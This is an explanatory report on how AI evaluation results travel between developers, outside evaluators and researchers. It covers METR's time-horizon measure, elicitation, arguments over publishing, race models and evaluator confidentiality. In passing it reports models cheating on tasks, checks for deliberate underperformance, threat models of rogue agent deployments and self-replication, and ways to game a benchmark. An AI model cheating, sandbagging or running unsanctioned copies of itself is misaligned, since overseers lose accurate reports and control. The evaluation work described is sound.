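# How AI evaluation results are shared among developers and safety researchers

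## What evaluation results are and how they reach other people

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from how it tends to behave. The companies that train AI models, known as developers or labs, test their own systems, and outside organisations, government institutes and individual researchers also run evaluations. A company may keep a result internal or share it in confidence with a testing organisation or a rival. Results may also appear publicly on the social network X, on the discussion forum LessWrong, in newsletters, or in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The route determines who can act on a result and who can find mistakes in it.

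### What an evaluation produces

The most familiar evaluation result is a score, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly on a fixed question set, usually called a benchmark. Beth Barnes founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, she describes evaluations that start from a threat model, an account of how something very bad might happen. Her team works out what an AI system would have to do for that to happen and turns those activities into tasks it can run repeatedly. Staff first fix spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then run the model on a separate test set and watch for signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

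Those signs appear in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Software flags runs in which the model may have used a trick to get its score, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and correct the scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Some of METR's confidence also came from OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading.

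The last stage of the process is a judgement about risk. METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. METR drew on tests of the companies' most capable internal models and on non-public information, including how the companies use those models internally. The scores alone are not enough to reconstruct that judgement, and readers who are given only the judgement have little evidence to check it against.

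### Why elicitation changes the score

Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Its effect can be larger than the difference between two generations of models. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with minimal prompting, solved 5% of the puzzles on a partly private set from ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle tests run by the non-profit ARC Prize. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had the same model write and refine many small programs for each puzzle and then select the most promising. His method reached 43%, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

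Computing effort has a similar effect, up to a point. OpenAI's o3 system scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, according to ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). In 2026, the gain from extra effort was smaller for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and soon levelled off. The model scored 62% on the second version of the puzzles at low effort and 72% at both medium and high, according to ARC Prize's X thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize left out the maximum setting because timeouts prevented the model from finishing.

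A capability score is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a full measure of what a model could do. Barnes told Filan that she knew of no systematic way to be confident that some untried technique would not work much better. Experience had been mildly reassuring, though. Her team tested GPT-4 before its release, and the public later discovered fewer surprising abilities than the team had forecast. METR (2024) tried to estimate roughly how large the problem was by measuring how much OpenAI's continued training of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had improved agents built on those models. METR's example protocol adds a safety margin for such gains, which the developer might make before its next round of tests or outsiders might make after stealing the model. A percentage reported without the prompts, tools and budget used to produce it is hard to compare with any other.

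### The time horizon

Much of the public discussion of AI progress turns on a single measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages their successful times. It runs the model on the same tasks, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, a procedure that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also sets out. The curve can take this form:

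p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has h = 2 hours and b = 1. The curve predicts that it will succeed on 89% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is therefore two hours. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success, is only 30 minutes, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

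A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the model works unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success is about even across two-hour tasks as a group, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

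The estimates are also less exact than a figure in hours and minutes suggests. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, complained that many people overstate its precision. METR (2026) announced that month that it had enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Analysis choices also affect the estimates. According to METR (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. There is still disagreement about how far to rely on the resulting graph.

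In November 2026 METR published a further update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relayed from MIT Technology Review. One new task asked models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This scoring depends on expert opinion, so an outsider cannot repeat it just by running code.

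### How outside testing began

The current form of outside testing is only a few years old. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small alignment theory organisation led by Paul Christiano, hired Barnes and started a project called ARC Evals, according to METR. (ARC is not connected with ARC Prize.) By 2023 the project had partnered with Anthropic and OpenAI and was testing whether their models could replicate autonomously, that is, survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of themselves.

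ARC Evals described a largely manual method. Researchers placed the model in a loop that repeatedly prompted it for its next action, and gave it the means to run code and control a browser. They carried out the safe actions and simulated the others. If the model sent an email, a researcher intercepted it and replied in the recipient's place. When the model got stuck, the team made small changes to the prompts and tried again.

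Barnes reported that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude could carry out the dangerous activities, though models managed several of the component steps, including, with some success, getting people to do things for them. She called the testing insufficient for many reasons. ARC Evals, which became an independent non-profit called METR in December 2023, likewise said that it had not yet completed an authoritative evaluation of any model. The result still appeared in several places. OpenAI described the GPT-4 test in that model's system card, ARC published its own account, which METR dates to 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release, and Barnes posted about it on LessWrong.

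### Who produces and uses the results

Developers hold the most information. They can test a model before anyone else has it, and they decide what outsiders may see. Outside evaluators test a developer's models without being part of that developer. One of them, METR, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. METR runs on donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, but it depends on developers for access to models and has accepted free usage from them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs its own tests and republishes other organisations' results, including METR's time horizons.

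Governments have their own bodies for this work. METR says it partners with the UK's AI Security Institute, provides technical help to the European AI Office, and belongs to a consortium under NIST, the US standards agency.

Independent researchers mostly work from results that others have published. Forecasters, who estimate when AI will reach given levels of ability, are among the heaviest users of these results. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's time-horizon measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

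People often belong to more than one of these groups. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and also writes a newsletter about AI forecasts.

### The channels compared

The table lists the main ways a result reaches other people. LessWrong is a public forum whose users have a strong interest in AI risk, and the Alignment Forum is its more specialised sister site. Evaluator agreements are the terms on which a developer lets outsiders test its models or read its internal data. The best-known industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers.

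| Channel | Who can read it | Speed | Who checks the claim | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and evaluators' reports | Anyone | Days to months of work | The publisher beforehand; outsiders afterwards, if the data are public | Dated document, sometimes with declared redactions |
| X | Almost anyone | Minutes | Nobody beforehand; replies afterwards | Posts, which their authors can delete |
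| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Anyone | Hours to weeks | Commenters, and sometimes readers of a draft | Dated post with its comments |
| Newsletters | Anyone, or subscribers | A day to a week | The writer, and sometimes readers of a draft | Archived article |
| Evaluator agreements | The developer and the evaluator | Often before release | The evaluator, within the access it has | Private report, sometimes with a public version |
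| Industry bodies | Member companies | Rarely public | Members | Occasional public summaries |
| Closed chats and shared drafts | Invited people | Minutes to days | Whoever is in the group | Usually none, apart from a line of thanks |

A single result usually passes through several of these. On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that AI capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what that might imply for the speed of individual researchers. By 9 November Mowshowitz (2026) had published a long digest, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 12 November Davidson (2026) revised his forecasts in a LessWrong post, *Updates from METR report*.

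This commentary could not replace a check of the underlying evidence, most of which Anthropic had redacted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's main chart with different trend lines, and the published figures allowed little more analysis than this.

The time-horizon results are easier to test because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human completion times and found that the growth rate was more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler still had to ask METR for more data to test one possible bias.

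### What is known about the private channels

The lower rows of the table rest partly on inference. Evaluator agreements are the best documented private route because evaluators describe some of their terms. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved the non-public evidence that could appear in the public version. METR has also published its general approach to protecting confidential information. In the Anthropic assessment, METR was free to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

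Closed chats and shared drafts leave much less evidence. Cotra thanked Ryan Greenblatt for feedback and help with modelling, and three other people for comments, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. These four people probably saw a draft, or at least heard its argument, before it was published. The acknowledgement does not show when, or whether any of them passed it on. Cotra also said that she had not seen the unredacted METR report, so the acknowledgement is not evidence that confidential results circulated with the draft.

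## Deciding whether a capability result should be shared

Publishing a capability result can help regulators, safety researchers and developers prepare for what AI systems can do. It can also show investors and rival developers that more is possible than they had thought, which may lead them to move faster. People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about which effect is larger. Some treat general capability measurements as an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information, while others think withholding them would be more dangerous.

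### Christiano's case for sharing

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) is a detailed early argument for openness. Paul Christiano wrote it at the request of the ARC Evals team, which he had helped to start, but he spoke only for himself. He argued for sharing test results, the tasks behind them, descriptions of what AI agents do well and badly, and small improvements in agent design that testers cannot easily separate from the results. When ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without transcripts or details of the agents, he added a note saying the team should eventually share much more of that material.

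The argument starts with the danger of underestimating a model, because developers choose their precautions according to what they think it could do. How much to spend on preventing a leak, for example, depends on how much harm the leaked model could cause. Even a cautious developer can underestimate its model by wrongly assuming that it cannot tell a test from real use or cannot get around human control.

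Christiano expected information about capabilities to be one of the main drivers of government policy, unless there was a major accident first. He expected it to affect policy more than investment or researchers' interest. Clear evidence would also make reckless positions harder to defend in public.

People who work with language models every day already have a good intuitive sense of what the models can do, so a published test mostly informs outsiders. The people pushing hardest for faster progress are probably the least affected. They are already short of computing power, money and trained staff, so more enthusiasm speeds progress less than it once did. Christiano also doubted that secrecy would hold back many technical ideas. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

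Christiano thought that realistic gains in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration, though he acknowledged that increases in understanding are hard to measure.

He was especially relaxed about sharing results that might speed up the development of AI agents, because he considered agents a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI. Agents work through steps that people can read, and he expected them to become about as useful as a person before they showed any serious reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). METR has since found many cases of cheating in its review of GPT-5, which makes this expectation look weaker. His general case for sharing does not depend on that expectation, because he also favoured sharing information about other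 kinds of models.

### How far the arithmetic depends on guesses

Part of Christiano's confidence came from a calculation about time. If a published result brings AI progress forward by one day, society loses a day to prepare. But early work also uses up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise have made later, so later progress slows and society regains some of the lost time. For work on agents, Christiano guessed that it would regain half a day. He also guessed that a day of preparation when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers can then study systems much closer to the dangerous ones.

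Let g be the share of a day that comes back and v the value of a later day compared with a present one. The net effect, in present days, is:

net = g × v − 1

With g = 0.5 and v = 2, the result is zero, because the half day regained later is worth as much as the day lost now. Christiano considered any value of g from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, and he thought v might often be much higher than 2. The table shows how the result changes with g and v.

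| Share of a day that comes back (g) | Later days worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If v stays at 2 and g varies across Christiano's range, the result changes from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days, so the calculation does not settle even whether acceleration is good or bad. Christiano was undecided too. He called the trade probably positive, but in the same passage he judged extra investment harmful, though much less harmful than people fear.

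g also depends on what the result leads people to do. Christiano noted that it must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding everything up by a day brings the outcome forward by a day. He thought it was above zero for software, where investment can still grow easily, and well below zero for more and better computing hardware. A result that persuades programmers to build better agents may therefore bring the outcome forward only slightly, while one that persuades investors to finance chip factories may bring it forward by more than a day for each day of progress gained.

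His ratio of 5 to 10 is somewhat more robust. It already includes a discount for regained time, but he did not say how large the discount is. If it halved the estimated harm from acceleration, removing it would lower the ratio to between 2.5 and 5, and the benefits of sharing would still outweigh the harm. If it cut the estimate by 90%, removing it would lower the ratio to between 0.5 and 1, and his conclusion would reverse. His conclusion would also fail if the benefits were less than a tenth of what he supposed, which is roughly what some critics believe.

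Both sides of the ratio have probably changed since 2023. A day lost in 2026 is closer to when Christiano expected time to be most valuable, and there is less time left to make it up. He also expected dangerous capabilities to become more obvious over the years, so outsiders may now learn less from each new measurement than they would have in 2023.

### The case against publishing

Critics in 2025 and 2026 have mostly focused on METR's time horizon. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by a critic who contributed a task to METR's test suite, examines whose decisions the time horizon graph has informed. Its examples include a New York Times article that described both optimists and worriers using the graph, an Atlantic article that treated it as evidence against an AI bubble, and a January 2026 post by two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia. The partners cited METR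 in calling the performance of long-horizon agents the one exponential curve to bet on.

On this view, the information helps AI companies, investors and suppliers more than the public, who can already form an impression of AI by using it. The writer concedes that governments seem to learn from the graph too, and that they may represent their citizens better than companies do. The examples are good evidence that investors cite METR, but the essay has no direct evidence that those investors would have spent less without the graph.

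The essay then compares the graph with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that his law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies invested enough to avoid falling behind the curve. A published trend in AI could work the same way, even if no developer trains directly on METR's tasks.

The dates are evidence against a strong version of this claim. In episode 47 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein recalled that a colleague drew the first version of the graph in December 2024, using that year's models, and found the horizon doubling about every four months. METR then added models going back to 2019, which gave a doubling time of seven months, and published in March 2025. The faster pace was therefore visible before investors or rivals could react to the graph. Publication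 may still have helped sustain that pace, but the trend alone is not enough to tell whether it did.

Defenders of the graph add that if it had a large effect on developers, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, customers would be choosing models by time horizon, and product plans would include a target horizon. They also argue that the leading companies already believe AI may soon speed up its own development, so the public mainly learns from the graph what the companies think. The essay's writer, however, believes that some companies do try to score higher.

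*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, explains how developers could inflate their models' measured time horizons. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's suite then held only 14 tasks of that length. Most tasks came from a collection called HCAST, which has a public description of each one, and those in this range mainly concern cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. A developer could write similar problems, or buy them from a data supplier, and train on them. One or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The author does not accuse developers of doing this deliberately, since they have commercial reasons to train on the same skills. The author also suspects that METR's graph has influenced investment, but has no inside knowledge of such decisions.

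Two METR researchers replied in the comments, each speaking personally. One showed that other curves fitted to the same data still produced exponential growth, because the tasks' lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. The other, who had worked on the original paper, agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks was among the main reasons people overrate the measure. The post's author accepted that the trend would probably survive a different curve, but still saw a problem in the overlap between METR's tasks and developers' priorities. METR enlarged the suite the next month, which made each task count for less but did not change developers' reasons to train on those skills.

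Publishing answers also creates a problem called contamination, in which test questions or solutions enter a model's training data and make later scores misleading for everyone who relies on them. Transformer reported that about 34% of HCAST's tasks, 64 in all, have public solutions, though it is unclear how many of them were among the 97 that METR used in the original graph.

The most direct objection to Christiano's ratio is that the intended audience may do nothing. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Guthmann (2026) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum whether measuring capabilities had positive expected value. Guthmann listed possible benefits, including better forecasts, tools for checking compliance with international treaties, earlier warnings, and knowing which defences to build. Michael Dickens replied that people with power ignore the warnings. Anthropic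 and OpenAI had recently found that their latest models might have crossed thresholds for serious danger, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had released them anyway. Nick Laing thought the net effect was probably negative, because benchmarks give companies clear targets, better tools for measuring progress and more investment. He expected only an obvious change in capability, or an accident that affected the public, to raise the alarm.

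Dickens was less sure about politicians. He does not talk with them, but guessed that they care more about plain abilities, such as writing good code, than about scores. The case for measurement is also stronger where a rule refers to it, because a law or company policy that takes effect at a stated level of capability needs some way to show that a model has reached that level. A sceptical legislator may accept such a rule more readily than an immediate restriction.

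Few results come with a rule of this kind. Rein said that METR measures general software and research skills because it is most concerned about AI that rapidly speeds up AI development. When asked what time horizon would signal that point, he said he would be much more concerned at roughly 40 hours, but added that METR did not really know. Policymakers also have to notice the result. The introduction to *The most important graph in AI right now*, a 2025 podcast interview with Barnes, described METR's numbers as widely discussed in Silicon Valley but largely unknown to policymakers. This supports the critics' account of who was listening and suggests that outsiders still had a great deal to learn, as Christiano had argued.

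### A race between two teams

The forum arguments mostly concern the extent to which information speeds up AI development. Game theorists have asked the related question of how knowing a rival's capability changes the risks that each side takes. The simplest model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the winning team determines whether the project succeeds or causes a disaster.

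In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

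Take two teams with full enmity (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2 (µ = 2), and suppose at first that neither team knows even its own capability. Each has an even chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by half that amount. However, it also adds the same amount of disaster risk to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. For n teams these effects balance at:

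s = µ / (e × n)

Here that equals 1. Both teams choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

Now let each team know its own capability but not its rival's. In the two-team equilibrium a team with capability c chooses:

s = c / (e + 1)

Each team sets its safety level at half its capability, up to a maximum of 1, which is full safety. A team with capability 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one with capability 1.2 chooses 0.6. The stronger team wins, so the chance of disaster is 20%. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the risk is 33%.

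If both capabilities are public, the gap between them decides the outcome. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the weaker team must cut its own safety to just below s minus the gap, and it can then expect a payoff of about that amount. If it stays behind, it can expect s × (1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when:

s = gap / e

The leader's safety level can't exceed its lead in capability, because the weaker team would then skip precautions and overtake it. With capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, the gap is 0.4, so the leader's safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If the weaker team's capability were only 0.2, the gap would be 1.4. The leader could then choose complete safety, and the risk would be zero, compared with 20% if each team knew only its own capability.

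Publicity therefore makes a close race more dangerous and a one-sided race safer. Across all possible pairs of capabilities in this example, the added danger outweighs the added safety, and the average risk is 42%. With lower enmity and a smaller range of capabilities, however, the order of the last two cases reverses.

| Two-team race | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
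|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more where enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and keeping knowledge private where either is high. They also warn that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach agreements.

The model leaves out much of what matters in the dispute over benchmarks. In it, teams do not choose how much to invest, no government acts, and nobody learns how dangerous the technology is. The zero in the first column also holds only if teams know nothing about their own prospects, which is not true of developers who test their models daily.

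### When public information makes a race safer

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states choose how much safety to give up, as before, but each state's score, k, now only affects its chance of winning:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

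In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and no longer stands for enmity. They call m decisiveness, meaning how much a lead matters. A lead of 0.2 gives the leader a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6, and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

When the model includes luck, public information about capabilities is usually safer than private information. Cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning when decisiveness is low, so two well-matched states that can see each other's capabilities become much more careful as luck matters more. If capabilities are private, weak states still suspect that they are behind and keep taking risks. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with enmity at 0.9, this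 happens once decisiveness reaches m = 6. They agree with the earlier paper that states are at least as safe when they know no one's capability, including their own, as when they know only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with past races, though these cases do not test it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its arsenal, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Proof of the real numbers might have prevented some of that race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration between close rivals, and it made the United States hurry. The missile case suggests that an exaggerated result can be more dangerous than an accurate one. Any benchmark score that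 a developer publishes without the test conditions carries this risk.

AI's place on the scale is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote when surveyed experts still thought human-level AI was decades away, and they warned that hype about fast, certain progress could increase risk. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and when progress is rapid and predictable. Both descriptions fit language models better in 2026 than in 2023, so AI may now be closer to the point where public information does harm.

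### Warnings and agreements

Both of these models fix the teams' information from the start, but a developer with a worrying result can choose whether to reveal it, and rivals also learn something from that choice. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a danger. A warning lets defenders reduce the danger, for example by repairing vulnerable software. It also gives a competitor reason to think that the laboratory is advanced, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose if the competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The competitor knows this, so it infers less progress from a warning than it otherwise would.

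A laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce risk overall if its only reward for them is a lower chance of an accident that would harm it too. This holds even though some warnings make a competitor speed up. Because the laboratory must spend resources checking its evidence and may lose part of its lead, it will warn only when it expects the resulting defences to reduce risk more than the faster race increases it. Other rewards, which Haotian Ding says include publicity, subsidies and legal protection, weaken this guarantee.

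In Ding's numerical example, which uses made-up values, when a laboratory's total reward for warning is moderate, the competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the overall chance of an accident falls by 0.02 percentage points. With a larger reward, the competitor speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident rises by 0.08 points. If the laboratory with the moderate reward can also report confidentially to defenders, the competitor speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the chance of an accident falls by 0.16 points, even though confidential reports provide only two-thirds as much protection as public ones.

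These results apply to a warning that reveals only the danger. Most capability results also report performance directly. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic published benchmark summaries alongside its warning about the hacking abilities of its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. Unlike the laboratory in Ding's analysis, an independent evaluator has no lead to lose and may gain attention by publishing, so its decision to publish is weaker evidence that publication is safe.

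Information can also help developers slow down together. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping another will give up first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, once the firm deploys them. A firm that breaks an agreement could use the delay to get ahead before anyone noticed. Results from unreleased models would be particularly useful for enforcing an agreement, but when there is no agreement, they are also the results most likely to alarm a close rival.

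### Questions for the holder of a result

These arguments do not support one rule for every result, but they suggest that a holder should first find out who would learn something new from it. If a model is already public, rivals can test it themselves, and a published score mostly informs people who cannot. If the model is unreleased, a score shows rivals how far its developer has got. Their response may depend on whether they are close behind, which the holder often cannot judge. If a result is already circulating as a rumour, publishing it may correct what rivals believe instead of alerting them.

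What recipients can do with the information depends on its form. A rival who sees a score learns that something is possible, and one who sees the method can also do it. For example, anyone who reads a description of Greenblatt's program-writing technique for the ARC puzzles can use it. A commenter on Christiano's post instead considered it harmful to share techniques for training base models, but safe to share evaluation results and most prompting methods. The holder of a result should assess the benefits just as concretely. Software maintainers can repair a flaw, and a regulator can apply an existing threshold. If nobody can name a decision that the result might change, the expected benefit is small and the critics' case is strongest.

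Finally, the holder should ask whether the choice can be undone. A correction can replace a wrong score, but it cannot recover money that investors have already spent or remove a test's answers from a model that has trained on them. Withholding is easier to reverse because the holder can still publish later, so a short delay is attractive when the main worry is revealing a method or a set of test questions. Delay has drawbacks if a developer is about to release the model with inadequate safeguards, or if legislators are about to vote, because the result may be of little use to them by the time it is published.

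## Agreements between developers and outside evaluators before release

Before outside evaluators test an unreleased model, they and the developer agree on what the evaluators may examine, how they must protect it and what they may publish, because the developer cannot take back what they learn. These terms largely determine how much of a result the public sees. They also affect how much readers should trust it, since a company that can edit or block a report may allow only favorable findings to be published.

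### What the two sides settle

Developers and evaluators first agree on the scope of the work. Evaluators may test a model themselves, review the developer's own tests, or study how the company uses its models internally, and each task requires different access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, evaluators can examine the whole model and train it further. Information about the model can include its training data, the company's own test results and details of its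 safeguards.

Giving evaluators more access to a model mainly reduces the chance that they miss a dangerous ability. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so evaluators learn more from a version without refusals. But more access also exposes more confidential information that could leak. Someone who can see next-word probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works with several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

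Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before release. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluators have had more than 20 business days. A longer period lets evaluators fix and rerun faulty tests, but it takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with the release date.

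When time is short, evaluators rely more on what the developer tells them. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 with ten business days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research abilities.

Agreements also cover payment. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does get free access from developers, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), ask that no reward depend on what an evaluator finds and that evaluators have no other significant business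 with the companies they assess. These rules reduce the financial pressure on evaluators, but an evaluator that will need access again still has a reason not to offend the company that grants it.

The developer usually checks a draft of the evaluator's report for factual mistakes and confidential information, so the agreement needs a deadline for that review. Without one, a slow review could delay a warning until after the model's release. The evaluator also needs the right to say that the developer removed material. Otherwise, readers may not be able to tell that evidence is missing.

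### METR's confidentiality rules

Developers also want to know how an evaluator will protect what it sees. METR has published an outline of its confidentiality rules as they stood on 17 February 2026. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and begins the names of documents and chat channels with the level so that staff do not have to remember it. The rules cover unreleased models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. Only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, when METR is testing it and which company made it.

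At METR, each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or read the model's outputs. They use a secret copy of METR's testing code, so colleagues cannot learn about the model from changes to the shared version.

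METR gives its staff a list of easy ways to leak confidential information by mistake. The display outside a conference room may show a meeting's title, and people may overhear a conversation through a thin wall. If staff say they have no access to one company's model but decline to answer about another's, the listener can guess that they have access to the second. The list also warns against forecasting on public prediction markets, where people bet on future events, if staff may have inside knowledge of the topic. A METR researcher who forecast an unusually high score for the next model could reveal the result of a private test.

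Under the policy, METR staff must base comments about developers on public information. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tasks. Outside official communication, they should avoid broad statements, such as that every company is far from building a model that can do a particular task. Someone who has seen several unreleased models would reveal something about them by making such a statement. For the same reason, readers should not take a METR employee's silence about a rumoured capability as evidence against it.

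New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in a live mock interview, and the organisation keeps a log of slips and near-misses. METR (2026) also reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, and it increased its spending on security. The incidents show why developers worry about leaks even when they trust the evaluators.

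### Redaction, editorial control and veto

A redaction right lets a developer remove non-public information from an evaluator's report. This leaves the evaluator's conclusion in place but may remove much of the evidence for it. Editorial control lets the developer change the conclusion or the wording, and a veto lets it stop publication.

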